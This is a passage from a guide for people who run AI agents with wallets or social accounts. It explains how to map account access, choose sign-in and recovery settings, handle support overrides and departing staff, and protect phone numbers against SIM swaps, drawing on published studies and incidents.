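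A score of exactly 1 always means that the account has a single point of failure. The combinations that contain the item that occurs most often add up to exactly 1, and any combination that works without that item raises the score above 1. A score of 1 therefore means that every combination needs the item, so losing it locks the owner out.

A score above 1 is a lower bound on the number of losses that would lock the owner out. The true number can be higher, especially for multisignature wallets. A wallet that needs two of three approvals scores 1.5, but it takes two losses to freeze it. One that needs three of five scores about 1.7, but it takes three. For these wallets, it is easier to calculate the number of losses by subtracting the approvals needed from the number of keys and adding one.

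The formula works only if the listed items can fail separately. One fire or burglary could take two security keys kept in the same drawer, so an accurate map would list the drawer as a single item. Dana also shouldn't keep the spare key next to the spare copy of her passwords, because anyone who got into the drawer could then open everything. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that someone who saves a site's emergency backup codes in the password manager beside the password has put both factors in one place. If Dana keeps the spares apart, her security score stays high, because every route still needs a key.

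Lockout is worse for an agent's operator than for an ordinary user, because the agent keeps running when its operator loses access. It signs in with credentials stored on the server, so it may go on trading or posting while Dana searches for her key. She needs at least one way to switch it off that doesn't depend on that key, such as a colleague with separate access to the server.

### What 185 people's accounts looked like

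In January 2023, Büttner and Gruschka recruited 94 Google users and 91 Apple users through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. About half lived in the United States and half in Germany. Participants listed their devices, opened their account settings, and reported which sign-in and recovery methods they had turned on and which device each method used. The researchers' software turned each participant's answers into a graph and scored it.

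No Google account scored high for security, and most scored low. Only two of the 94 users had a security key. A high score required using a key as the only second factor and turning off every recovery method, which nobody had done. Most Apple accounts scored medium, probably because Apple automatically uses any device signed in to an account as a second factor. Two Apple accounts scored high because their owners had registered a trusted device but no phone number.

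Ten Google users and 17 Apple users, about one participant in seven, had a lockout score of 1, meaning that losing a single item would lock them out of their account. That item was the main phone for all ten Google users and 16 of the Apple users. For most of them, the phone alone was also enough to get into the account.

The low Google scores depend heavily on one assumption. The researchers couldn't examine the inboxes that participants had named for recovery, so they gave every inbox a low score, and 76 of the 94 Google users had named one. A well-protected recovery inbox would have raised some of these scores, but the 22 Google users who relied on a password alone would have scored low regardless. An operator can avoid this assumption by including the recovery inbox on the map and scoring it separately.

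The sample is small, as Büttner and Gruschka acknowledge, and the participants were ordinary users reporting their own settings. Nobody has published a comparable study of people who run agents. Operators may be more careful than the participants, but they also have far more accounts to connect. The study shows that strong sign-in with weak recovery is common among ordinary users, but an operator's own map is much better evidence about that operator.

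The graphs are also static, while real services change what proof they require. Google may ask for different proof depending on the device someone signs in from, and *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects recovery. An account can therefore be somewhat harder to enter than its score suggests, or harder to recover. Access also changes during a takeover, because an intruder can add new ways in. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the method to cover this by modelling how credentials and accounts are added and removed as owners and adversaries use them. An operator who regains an account should redraw its part of the map from the current settings, since the old map won't include anything the intruder added.

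The most serious gap for anyone securing an agent is that Büttner and Gruschka left out customer service. Apple's support staff can restore an account, but the researchers found this hard to model or score and excluded it, along with recovery through a trusted contact. Their graphs would therefore not have shown Dana's worst route.

### What an agent's operator has to add

Nearly all of this research concerns one person's accounts. Radomirović (2025), in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs*, applies the graphs to organisations as well. He notes that some combinations of connections have led to cryptocurrency theft, while the absence of others has cost people access to their wallets. An agent adds several kinds of connection that a personal map would not have:

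| Add to the map | What it may open | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting dashboard | The server, the agent's instructions, and every credential on the server | Which other services could someone enter with those credentials? |
| Code repository | The server, if new code goes live automatically | Can one person's change reach the running agent without review? |
| API keys and access tokens | Whatever each one permits, usually without a second factor | Where does a copy exist, and can the provider narrow what it permits? |
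| Connected apps | Posting, reading or paying through the account that approved them | Does the app keep its access after a password change? |
| Former staff and contractors | Anything where their login, security key or phone number is still on file | Who removed them, and from which services? |

The hosting dashboard is often the most powerful item on the map. If aixbt's maintainer is right, the thief in that case needed only access to a dashboard. If the server installs whatever the repository contains, the repository needs the same protection.

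API keys don't fit the three-level scale well. Anyone who sees a key can copy it, as with a password, but nobody can guess it, so its security depends on where the copies are. The operator can draw an arrow to the key from every place that holds a copy, such as the server, a developer's laptop or an old chat message, and give the key the lowest score among those places. A key in one of Moltbook's exposed conversations would have scored low however well its owner guarded the server.

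An agent that pays without supervision must use a credential that works without a person touching a security key, so the wallet's ordinary spending can never be as well protected as Dana's email. The map is more useful if the wallet has two boxes, one for spending within the limit and one for changing the limit. The agent's key should open only the first, and no route should lead from the hosting dashboard to the second. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) splits email in the same way. It draws an open session on a phone separately from full control of the account, since someone who picks up the phone can read the mail but may be unable to change the password.

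Connected services can also link accounts that look separate. Bankr said that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled its wallet, so a map of that wallet needs an arrow from the X account. Under the rule for alternatives, the wallet then can't score higher than the X account, however well its key is protected.

Former staff's access is easy to overlook because it causes no trouble while they remain friendly. The operator should go through each service's list of members, registered security keys and recovery numbers, and check who each entry belongs to. A shared password that a contractor once knew is a route into the account until somebody changes it.

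### Drawing the map

Hammann and colleagues drew graphs with 20 people in interviews that lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Their order of questions also suits an operator. They asked first about devices and how each one unlocks, then about how the person stores passwords, and then about email accounts, because so many other accounts depend on them. For every account, they asked what the owner needs to sign in and what happens if they forget the password. They then asked about accounts that sign the person in to other services, and about devices that stay signed in. If participants didn't know how to recover an account, the interviewer asked them to check its settings. An operator with a team should ask everyone who has access the same questions, since each person has their own phone and inbox.

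The graphs contained 30 to 59 items each, although the researchers didn't try to capture everything. All 20 participants had an incomplete view of their own arrangements, and several were surprised by how much depended on their phone or email. Seven had loops of accounts that could unlock one another, such as two email accounts that each served as the recovery address for the other. If access to each account in a loop is enough to open the next, every account in it gets the score of the weakest. A loop can also look like a backup without being one, because someone locked out of both inboxes can't use either to recover the other.

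Participants were mostly young, many were probably students, and most had an interest in security, so carelessness probably doesn't explain why nobody had a full picture. Operators can expect to forget accounts too. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph from a person's email archive and the data exports that privacy law entitles them to. An operator without such a tool can search the inbox for welcome messages and password resets to find forgotten accounts.

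The operator can use the map to test for particular losses instead of relying only on the three-level scores. Hammann and colleagues checked which accounts an attacker could take over by reading the person's text messages, using a known password, getting past a weak secret such as a security question, or stealing a device. They called an account's recovery route a backdoor if it let in one of these attackers when the normal sign-in would have kept them out. For an agent, it makes sense to add a supplier's employee who resets an account for the wrong caller, and a former contractor whose access nobody removed. For each case, the operator marks every box that opens and follows the arrows until nothing new opens. If the marks reach the wallet's spending limit or the agent's social account, that route needs attention.

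This test also finds details that scores don't show. Almost half of the participants let text messages appear on a locked phone, so anyone holding the phone could read a recovery code without unlocking it. To show this weakness, a map needs separate boxes for the locked and the unlocked phone. Turning off message previews fixes it.

The finished map lists the weakest ways into the agent's money and audience, so the operator should keep it offline and leave passwords out of it. The operator should also update it whenever someone joins or leaves, a supplier changes its recovery rules, or the agent gets a new tool, because waiting for a yearly review could leave a new route open for months.

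## Choosing sign-in and account recovery settings

Once an operator has mapped which accounts give access to others, they can start changing settings. The email account comes first, because password reset links sent there can give access to most of the others. The agent's social accounts come next, then hosting and code. For each account, the operator has to choose a way to sign in and a way to recover access.

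### Signing in to the email account

A password alone is too weak for these accounts because anyone who learns it can sign in from anywhere. An app code, a short number that an authenticator app generates about every 30 seconds, stops a thief who has only the password. It doesn't protect against a fake sign-in page, because someone fooled into typing their password there will usually type the code too.

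Passkeys and security keys solve that problem in the same way, which *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) describes. When the owner registers, the device creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in the site sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature against the public key. The signature is valid only for the site's real address, and the device won't sign on a lookalike address even if the owner hasn't noticed the difference. The site also stores no secret that a thief could reuse.

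A security key stores the private key in a small piece of hardware, which the key never leaves. Most passkeys instead sync, meaning that Apple, Google or a password manager copies them to the owner's other devices through encrypted cloud storage. Losing a phone then does little harm, but the passkeys are only as safe as the cloud account used to sync them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for federal agencies' online services. The guidelines accept synced passkeys, but they list a key store that can be opened with only one factor among the threats to plan for. At the highest of their three levels of sign-in strength, they require a key that nobody can export from its device, according to NIST's *Change Log*. That rules out synced passkeys but not passkeys that stay on one device, since the same revision dropped the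 older requirement for separate hardware.

*A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) says passkeys remove the need for a way to recover credentials. It also warns that a passkey is lost with its device, and that syncing makes the owner dependent on one company's platform. The warnings matter more to an operator than the benefit, because the service will keep some recovery procedure anyway and a passkey does nothing to protect that procedure. Rao and Sonkeri's *Lost & Found* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, was about the risks of account recovery in a "passwordless future."

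Bhardwaj and Sastry searched the 100,000 most popular websites for passkey support and found that the major services mainly offer passkeys alongside passwords and older second factors. They did not measure how many people use passkeys. Adding a passkey therefore tends to leave the older sign-in methods active, and the operator has to look for a separate setting to turn them off.

Two security keys, kept in different places, are the best choice for the email account of an agent with a treasury or a large following. A synced passkey is reasonable for an agent with a small allowance, provided the cloud account behind it has its own strong second factor. A Google account's passkey is a poor backup if it syncs only through that same account, because the owner can't reach it after losing every signed-in device.

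### Ways back into the inbox

| Way back | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Second security key | As strong as the first | Useless if the owner stores it with the first |
| Backup codes, which the service issues in advance and which each work once | Need no phone, company or network of helpers | Whoever finds the sheet has the factor |
| Recovery email | Survives the loss of every device | Lowers the account to the security of the other inbox |
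| Recovery phone | Hard to forget | Depends on the mobile carrier |
| Recovery contact, a trusted person who receives a code for the owner | Survives a fire or a burglary | Adds the contact's own accounts to the map |
| Identity documents | Survive the loss of everything else | Somebody at the company has to judge them |

For most operators, the second key and the backup codes should be enough for account recovery, and they can then remove the recovery email and phone. This setup is unusual. In the survey by Büttner and Gruschka, 64 of 94 Google users had a recovery phone, while only eight had turned on backup codes.

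NIST's rules help in judging what a provider offers. A backup code must contain at least 64 random bits, and the service must replace it after use. A code sent by text message must expire within ten minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours. Before restoring access to an account with two-factor sign-in, a service must require two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a factor the person still has, or a repeat of the original identity check. A single emailed link doesn't meet that standard. Private companies don't have to follow NIST, but many say they do. A company that cites the earlier edition by Grassi, Fenton and colleagues is using rules that NIST replaced on 1 August 2025.

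Some platforms also run protection programmes for people who expect targeted attacks. Google's Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key, restricts which outside apps can read the account's data, and makes recovery slower and stricter. Anyone joining should first read the current terms, which platforms often revise, and check that the programme would allow any outside app their agent uses to read mail.

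Google also adjusts its recovery requirements to how risky an attempt looks. Büttner and colleagues tested this between October 2021 and March 2022 on four of their own accounts, trying every combination of familiar and unfamiliar browsers and IP addresses. On accounts with a phone as second factor, someone using a familiar browser could start a recovery without access to the inbox. Google then imposed a 48-hour wait and notified the owner, who could stop the recovery. This did not work from an unfamiliar browser. An account with no recovery options and no signed-in phone could not be recovered, even from the usual browser and address.

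It helps an operator to keep one ordinary computer signed in at a regular location, since Google may give weight to it during account recovery. That computer then needs guarding, because an intruder using it would look like the owner. Büttner and colleagues also found that the recovery procedure could change from one day to the next on the same account with the same settings, so one successful rehearsal doesn't guarantee that the next will succeed.

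### What happened when researchers gave up their second factor

Google seems to be unusually careful about account recovery. According to a summary by Büttner and colleagues, Li and colleagues examined 239 popular services in 2017 and 2019 and found that most relied on an email address or phone number for recovery. Later studies examined what happens when an account owner who uses two-factor sign-in loses the second factor.

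*We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) first examined the help pages of 1,303 websites that offered multi-factor authentication (MFA). The most common documented way to recover an account was contacting support (38% of sites), followed by backup codes (35%). A quarter of the sites published nothing about recovery. Security keys or other hardware were accepted for sign-in at 179 sites, but none listed a spare device as a recovery method.

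They then opened accounts on 71 sites in August and September 2022, turned on the first second factor each site offered, and waited a week. They then asked to get back in without that factor or any backup code, though they still had access to the email inbox. They regained 37 accounts and lost 30, and four sites never answered. Access to the inbox was enough at 26 of the 37, including six where email was itself the second factor. Four sites restored access at the first request without asking for anything else.

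Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues (2023), in *Adventures in Recovery Land*, ran a similar test on 78 services and regained 52.6% of the accounts, compared with 52.1% for Amft and colleagues. They focused mainly on how well services prepare users for losing their second factor. During set-up, 28 services never mentioned that it might go missing. About four-fifths offered a backup, but only a fifth required users to set one up. After the factor was lost, only 20 sign-in pages linked directly to a form that could help.

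The testers were the real owners, so the roughly 50% failure rate means that about half of their attempts ended in a lockout. Where access to the inbox alone was enough to succeed, someone who had broken into that inbox might also have recovered the account.

The figure doesn't give the odds at any particular provider, however. Amft and colleagues used free, almost empty accounts, and some support staff gave this as a reason for letting them in. Any service that recognised the testers' computers without saying so would also have seemed more lenient than it would be towards a stranger. But the researchers left out banks and other sites that required identity documents at sign-up, which may well be stricter. The tests are also four years old, and nobody seems to have repeated them in full, so sites may have improved since. Google, for example, added passkeys in spring 2023. The closest later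 evidence is a 2024 test by Wang and colleagues, which found that single-factor password resets were still common.

Amft's testers still knew their passwords, so an emailed confirmation added to a factor they already had, and NIST's rule would allow this. The protection is gone if the same inbox can also reset the password, so this is worth checking for any account. An account set up that way has a single factor, whatever its settings page shows.

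### Asking a provider about support overrides

A support override like the one at Dana's registrar is hard to see from the settings page. Companies have good reason to keep this power, because some customers do lose every way to sign in at once. But it leaves the decision to a person who has never met the customer, has only a few facts to compare, and whose job is to help people who ask.

Companies gave Amft and colleagues widely varying answers. Some reasoned that because the account was barely used, letting them in would do no harm, while others used the same fact to argue that losing the account would do no harm. Nine sites let them in after explicitly warning that they would not. Only nine of the 71 sites had help pages that correctly described both the second factors and the recovery methods on offer. *Domijn* (2026), which tested the help desks of domain registrars, notes that simple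 measures against impersonation exist.

The better practices in the 2022 test are worth asking for by name. Ten sites accepted only the original second factor or the backup that the owner had set up beforehand. Three waited between three and 14 days before removing the second factor, and sent the owner several warnings in the meantime. Useful questions to a provider are:

1. Can your staff remove a second factor, or change the email address on the account, at a customer's request?
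2. Can we switch this off for our account? If so, who can switch it back on, and does that take the same phone call?
3. If it stays on, does the caller have to use something we registered in advance?
4. How long do you wait before the change takes effect, and which addresses do you notify?
5. Does a second employee have to approve it?
6. Where is this written down?

The second question matters most, because the lock adds very little if the person who answers the phone can lift it for a caller who reports being locked out. The last question has some backing in NIST's rules, which allow recovery through a company's agent as an alternative method but require the company to base it on a risk analysis and document it. The company must also send a notice of every recovery, support at least two notification addresses per account, and tell the owner in each notice what to do if they didn't ask for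 the change. Operators should fill in both addresses and use a colleague's for one of them, because a warning sent only to the inbox under attack may never reach the owner.

Providers' written policies often differ from their actual practice, so a reassuring answer from a provider is only moderate evidence. A contract clause is better because the provider has something to lose if it breaks the contract. Operators can also test the automatic recovery procedure on their own spare account, after reading the terms of service (Amft and colleagues skipped 20 sites whose terms prohibited such tests). If a provider can't say what its staff can reset, the operator should let that account control less.

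### The agent's social accounts

An agent usually posts with an access token, so people rarely need to sign in to its account by hand, and a strict sign-in causes little trouble. An operator who opens the settings once a month can easily fetch a security key from a safe, though this would be a nuisance for a person who posts ten times a day. If a creator's own profile is as influential as Andy Ayrey's, it needs the same protection.

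Changing sign-in settings can also change recovery settings, so the recovery page is worth checking after every change to the sign-in page. When Büttner and colleagues tested LinkedIn in early 2023, adding a phone number as a second factor automatically turned it on for recovery as well. Büttner and Gruschka noted that Facebook did not allow the same number to be used for both. An operator who stops using text-message codes should confirm that the number has been removed from both the sign-in and recovery settings.

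More importantly, though, LinkedIn still required the second factor after a password reset by email in every set-up the researchers tried. An operator can check whether any platform does the same by resetting the password on their own account. If the new password alone opens the account, the recovery inbox needs protection at least as good as the account's.

The extra checks that platforms make on suspicious attempts varied a lot in quality. LinkedIn and Amazon responded to some attempts with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, which slows down an attacker trying thousands of accounts but barely affects one who wants a particular account. Dropbox and the games shop GOG showed no change. Büttner and colleagues rank the three kinds of extra check they saw, from lowest to highest, as a CAPTCHA, questions about the account's history, and a second factor the owner registered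 in advance. An influential account should be on a platform that uses a pre-registered second factor for these checks, or at least have a recovery inbox on one that does.

Good settings won't prevent every account takeover. SlowMist recorded that Bankr's X account had a passkey when an outsider took it over, and how the outsider got in is still unexplained. Operators who can get a named contact at the platform, through a business account or a paid support plan, should arrange one before they need it.

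### Hosting and code accounts

Several people usually need access to the hosting dashboard and the code repository, which makes these accounts easier to recover but harder to manage. The best recovery method is to have two administrators, each with their own login, keys and inbox, so that either can restore the other's access without calling the provider. Amft and colleagues found 159 sites whose help pages sent users to a local administrator for recovery. Since a colleague then approves the recovery, the two should agree in advance to confirm any request in person or on a phone number they already have.

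In the 2022 test, two business services asked the account's owner to approve the removal of a team member's second factor. This safeguard makes sense for a team, but it doesn't protect a lone administrator. When the account had only one user, the request and the approval both went to the same inbox.

Recovery through the company can be slow or impossible here. Thirteen sites in the test demanded documents such as an identity card or a bank receipt, and the researchers lost those accounts because they declined to send any. These sites included cryptocurrency, payment, domain registration and hosting companies, though other companies of the same kinds required only access to an email inbox. The researchers lost another six accounts because they couldn't reach support, in some cases because free plans didn't include it.

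An operator can prepare for both problems by putting the account in a legal name it can prove, preferably the company's, choosing a plan that includes support, and keeping invoices somewhere outside the account. An agent's hosting is sometimes still registered to a developer's nickname and personal card from the start of the project, which makes it harder to prove ownership to a help desk. Amft and colleagues advise services against relying on identity documents, because a service that knows little about its customer has little to compare them with. An operator should therefore treat documents as a last resort and register keys and codes as well.

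Where the provider allows it, the dashboard should also ask for the security key again before it shows or creates an API key.

### Strict recovery and the risk of lockout

Closing weak routes raises the risk of lockout, as it did for Dana, and services disagree about how many to close. IDPro, a professional association for people who run identity systems, compares several services in its guide. It says Reddit offers no recourse to a user who has lost the password, the second factor and the backup codes. IDPro concludes that any of the approaches may be right, depending on the threat. Apple lets its customers choose. In January 2023, according to Büttner and Gruschka, a user could create a printable recovery key, which then became the only way to recover the account.

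Strict sign-in and recovery settings are easier to justify for an agent that holds assets than for most accounts, because a thief can move crypto or post a token link within minutes, and the loss is usually permanent. But a lockout can be just as permanent, so the choice depends on what the operator could rebuild. A server is replaceable if the code and credentials exist elsewhere, and an email address on the operator's own domain can move to another mail company. A following on X can't be moved, and funds can't be recovered if their only key is gone. For replaceable accounts, an operator can turn off every weak sign-in or recovery method and accept the chance of starting again. Irreplaceable accounts need strict settings too, but only after the operator has set up backup ways to get in that don't depend on each other.

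Waiting periods ease the conflict between letting owners back in and keeping intruders out. The wallet behind the fake Truth Terminal token sold everything within 45 minutes, so even a one-day wait on recovery is long by comparison. A rightful owner can usually put up with the wait if a colleague can pause the agent in the meantime. But a delay only works if somebody reads the warnings, and it doesn't stop an intruder who is already signed in. NIST says that recovery may involve long waits but doesn't require them, so operators can't assume that a provider has one.

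Many people find out too late that their backup codes or spare keys don't work. Of the 39 sites in the 2022 test that issued backup codes, only six checked that the user had kept them. Operators can test their own by using one code on the day they save the sheet and signing in with the second key every few months. They should do this from where they store the spare, which also shows whether anyone can still find it.

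### Shared accounts, connected apps and departing staff

When people share a login, operators can't remove one person without disrupting everyone else, or tell from the sign-in log who did what. Hosting companies, code repositories and many email services let each person have their own login with limited powers, and operators should set these up even for a team of two. Some social platforms also let an account owner authorize others to post without giving them the password.

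When several people share one login, each can register their own labelled security key on it, and the password can stay in a shared vault. Synced passkeys suit shared accounts less well because a copy may end up in someone's personal cloud account, where the operator can't see or delete it. NIST lists losing track of synced keys as a threat, along with people selling old devices that still hold working keys. People can hand back a security key, but with either type of credential, the operator also has to remove it from the account to stop it from working.

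An app approved to connect to an account holds an access token and often a second token for renewing the first. NIST warns that both may stay valid long after the person who approved the app has signed out. Whether a password change cancels them depends on the service. The operator should open each account's list of connected apps, remove the ones nobody recognises or uses, and limit the rest to the permissions they need. For example, a scheduling tool that only needs to post shouldn't be able to read private messages. The agent's own program is usually on the same list, so it's worth practising how to cancel and reissue its token before an emergency.

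Signing in to other services through Google or a similar provider can mislead an operator in the same way. NIST notes that the sessions at the provider and at the other service end independently. Closing a former employee's Google account stops new sign-ins through it but may leave them signed in to a hosting dashboard they opened last week. Help pages won't always explain this. Markert, Adhikari and Das (2023), in *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites*, checked 158 sites for advice to owners of hacked accounts, including how to cut off unwanted access. On average, the sites gave between 37% and 77% of the advice the researchers looked for.

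When somebody leaves, the operator can work through the services on the map in this order:

1. Transfer anything that runs under the person's own login, such as a scheduled task or an approved app, so that the agent doesn't stop when the login closes.
2. Close their logins, starting with email, and end their open sessions at each service separately.
3. On shared accounts, remove their keys, passkeys, phone numbers and recovery addresses, then change the password and issue new backup codes.
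4. Replace every API key and access token they could read, including any on their laptop.
5. Change the contact names that each provider has on file.

The last step, updating the account owner listed with the registrar and the hosting company, is easy to miss because it involves no credentials. If either company still lists a former contractor as the owner, its support staff would be following their own rules by letting that person back in.

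## Phone numbers and mobile carriers

A phone number is an entry in a mobile carrier's records, so an operator can't lock it in a safe as they could a security key. The entry links the number to one SIM card, the removable or built-in chip that identifies a phone to the network. Whoever holds that SIM receives the number's calls and texts, including sign-in codes, password reset links and a bank's call to check a payment. They don't get anything saved on the old phone, such as passwords or the codes in an authenticator app. An account that never uses the number for sign-in, password resets or payment checks is therefore safe from a SIM swap.

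Many companies treat a phone number as proof of who someone is. Krebs on Security's *New T-Mobile Breach Affects 37 Million Accounts* (2023) calls phone numbers "de facto identity documents" because so many services let people reset a password from a link in a text message. The article adds that people also lose their numbers through divorce, the end of a job or money trouble. If a developer's number is on a former employer's or relative's plan, the account holder can decide what happens to it. Carriers also give abandoned numbers to new customers, who may then receive messages meant for the previous owner.

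### Why carriers move numbers

When customers lose or break a phone, buy a new one or switch to a cheaper carrier, somebody has to move their number to another SIM. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, says in *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023) that the vast majority of these requests are legitimate. It worried that strict checks could leave honest customers unable to call the emergency services and would make it harder to change carriers. US law also requires carriers to let survivors of domestic violence take their line out of a shared account. So carrier staff handle a steady flow of urgent, honest requests from people who may have just lost the phone that would best prove their identity.

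A phone number can move to a new SIM at the same carrier or to a different carrier. When an outsider arranges a move to a different carrier, the FCC (2021) calls it port-out fraud. Both kinds of move have the same result for the victim, but carriers often have a separate lock for each, so an operator needs both locks.

### The false post from the SEC's account

In January 2024, investors were waiting for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to decide whether funds that hold bitcoin could trade on stock exchanges. On the afternoon of 9 January, the SEC's X account falsely announced that the agency had approved them. About 15 minutes later, the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, corrected the post from his own account. According to the Justice Department, the price of bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post and fell by more than $2,000 after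 the correction.

The SEC later explained that an outsider had gained control of the phone number on the account through the mobile carrier and then reset the password. The outsider did not get into the SEC's own systems. The account had no multi-factor sign-in at the time because X's support staff had switched it off in July 2023, at the request of SEC staff who were having trouble signing in. It stayed off until after the takeover, so for six months anyone who could reset the password could post as the regulator. Codes sent by text would not have helped much, since they would have gone to the same number.

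Prosecutors charged Eric Council Jr., of Alabama, with moving the number for others who then used the account. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and in May 2025 a federal judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $50,000.

The losses fell on people who traded on the false post, not on the SEC, and the authorities have published no total. The post was easy to believe because many traders already expected an approval, and the real one came the next day. An agent with a large following poses the same kind of risk to people who act on its posts, and a spending policy on its wallet does not reduce that risk. A simple written note, with a date and a person's name, each time somebody switched off a protection "for now" would have helped the SEC.

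### Taking the number off the accounts

It makes sense to stop accounts from accepting the phone number before locking it with the carrier, because a lock works only if the carrier honours it. An account that no longer accepts the number stays protected even if the carrier makes a mistake.

The account access graph should already show most places that accept the number. To find others, everyone with access to the agent's accounts should look through the text messages on their own phone, since services that have sent a code or an alert will usually appear there. The bank, the crypto exchange, the carrier's own website and messaging apps are easy to forget. If the team gives the agent instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, those accounts are also tied to phone numbers. All three offer an extra PIN or password that the app asks for when somebody sets up the number on a new phone,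 and the operator should turn it on.

After setting up a second security key and backup codes, the operator can remove the phone number from both the sign-in page and the recovery page. According to Krebs on Security, many services that require a number at sign-up let the customer delete it afterwards. The operator can then start a password reset, without completing it, to check whether the service still offers to send a text.

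Support staff may still use a phone number on file to confirm a caller's identity after the sign-in page stops accepting it, so the operator needs to ask the company about this. Some banks insist on sending codes by text. The operator can ask such a bank for approvals in its app or for a code-generating device. If the bank offers neither, whoever controls the phone number may be able to approve payments, so the account shouldn't hold more than the agent needs in the near future.

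### Turning on the carrier's locks

A SIM lock is an instruction to the carrier not to move a number to another SIM, and a port-out lock is an instruction not to release it to another carrier. T-Mobile calls them SIM Protection and Port-Out Protection, Verizon calls them SIM Protection and Number Lock, and AT&T's Wireless Account Lock covers both. The customer turns them on, usually in the carrier's app, and has to turn them off before changing phones. It is easy to leave them off afterward, as the SEC did with multi-factor authentication on its X account.

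A lock that the customer can remove in an app is only as secure as the sign-in to that app. The carrier account should therefore be on the map and have its own password, a well-protected recovery email and, if the carrier allows it, a second factor that doesn't arrive by text. On a company plan, the operator should also find out which colleague administers the account, because that person may be able to unlock everyone's line.

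Whether staff can override the lock matters just as much. *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2024), a submission to the FCC by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US research and advocacy group, describes several failures at AT&T. One customer, Terpin, had the carrier raise his account to a higher security level, with an instruction that staff should accept only a new passcode. According to his lawsuit, his number was moved anyway. Another customer, Shapiro, alleged that he lost control of his number four times. EPIC also cites an employee who made more than two dozen unauthorised swaps in a month without AT&T noticing. These events predate the current locks, but they are a reason to ask a carrier whether its software blocks a locked number from moving or whether the lock is a note that employees are supposed to read.

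The operator should also have the carrier send its alerts by email, because a text sent after the number has moved reaches the wrong person.

EPIC doubts that most customers will use optional locks. It points to a December 2021 survey about credit freezes, which stop anyone from opening new loans in a person's name. Fewer than a third of respondents had ever used one, and only 3% had done so after being told of a data breach. This is a fair objection to a public policy that relies on locks, but it matters less to a single operator, who can turn them on today.

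### Whether a second number is worth having

Some operators get a separate number that they never publish and use only for sign-in codes. This makes sense if an important account still requires a phone number after the operator has changed everything else. Somebody who knows the operator's public number then doesn't know which number receives the codes.

A private number may not stay secret, though. The carrier's staff can see it, every service that uses it keeps a copy, and either may leak it. The T-Mobile breach that Krebs on Security reported in January 2023 affected 37 million accounts. A private number therefore needs the same two locks as a public one. It also needs to stay active, because a carrier may cancel an idle prepaid line and later reassign the number. An operator who has taken the phone number off every account gains little from a second one and has another bill to pay.

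Another option is a number from an internet phone service, which has no SIM card to swap. But its security depends on the sign-in to the service, and many banks refuse such numbers.

### What the FBI's figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims, mostly Americans. Its totals for SIM swaps have fallen every year since 2022. The latest figures come from the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, and the earlier ones come from previous reports in the series. The averages are calculated from these figures.

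| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,026 | $72.7 million | $35,900 |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,400 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,500 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $17,900 |

The number of complaints halved in 2023 and has hardly changed since, but losses have kept falling, so the average reported theft now brings in less. Perhaps more of the accounts holding large sums stopped accepting text codes, but the FBI doesn't offer an explanation. EPIC puts total losses for 2018 to 2020 at $12 million, an average of $4 million a year, which is still below the 2025 figure.

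SIM swaps made up about one in a thousand of the complaints the FBI received in 2025, and a still smaller share of the $20.9 billion in losses. The true number of SIM swaps is certainly higher, because some victims never report and others go to the police, the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission instead (EPIC counts hundreds of complaints a year to those last two agencies). Some victims who do contact the FBI may report only the stolen money or identity, never learning that a SIM swap came first, so their cases are probably counted in another category. Under-reporting would cast doubt on the downward trend only if, since 2022, victims had become less willing to report or the FBI had started sorting complaints differently.

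Large single thefts are a bigger problem for reading the trend. In one T-Mobile case, which an arbitrator decided in the customer's favour, thieves took about $37 million in cryptocurrency. That is more than the FBI's total for SIM-swap losses in either 2024 or 2025, and one such complaint would have tripled the 2025 total.

Losses from people posing as bank support are far larger than those from SIM swaps. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, and the alert it links to them concerns criminals who impersonate the staff of financial institutions. The average loss was about $76,500, more than four times the average for a SIM swap. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since the FBI lists SIM swaps as a separate crime type and account takeover as a trend that may cut across several types. But that doesn't explain a twentyfold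 gap in total losses, and the gap should affect how operators divide their time. Removing a phone number from an account doesn't protect a team member who trusts the wrong caller. The usual defence is a rule, with no exceptions, that nobody on the team gives out a code, approves a sign-in or changes a setting during a call they didn't make. Instead, they hang up and ring the number in the contract or on the back of the card.

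### T-Mobile's claim of a 99% fall

In 2020, researchers at Princeton University published a test of how five US carriers checked customers who asked for a new SIM. All five relied on checks an outsider could defeat. The results are now a historical baseline because carriers have since changed their procedures, with T-Mobile reporting the largest improvement.

T-Mobile said in November 2026 that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022. *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the company attributes the drop to tighter identity checks, biometric verification and its two locks. Compromises of employee credentials through phishing (fake messages and sign-in pages) also fell by more than 99%, after T-Mobile gave its staff security keys.

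The figure for employees makes the figure for customers easier to believe. EPIC says carrier employees, or outsiders using employees' accounts, often carry out SIM swaps. If most swaps at T-Mobile in 2022 happened this way, protecting staff sign-ins would have prevented many of them at once. T-Mobile has also restored self-service SIM transfers in its app, which it had restricted in 2022 over security concerns, and it presumably wouldn't have done so if SIM swaps were still widespread.

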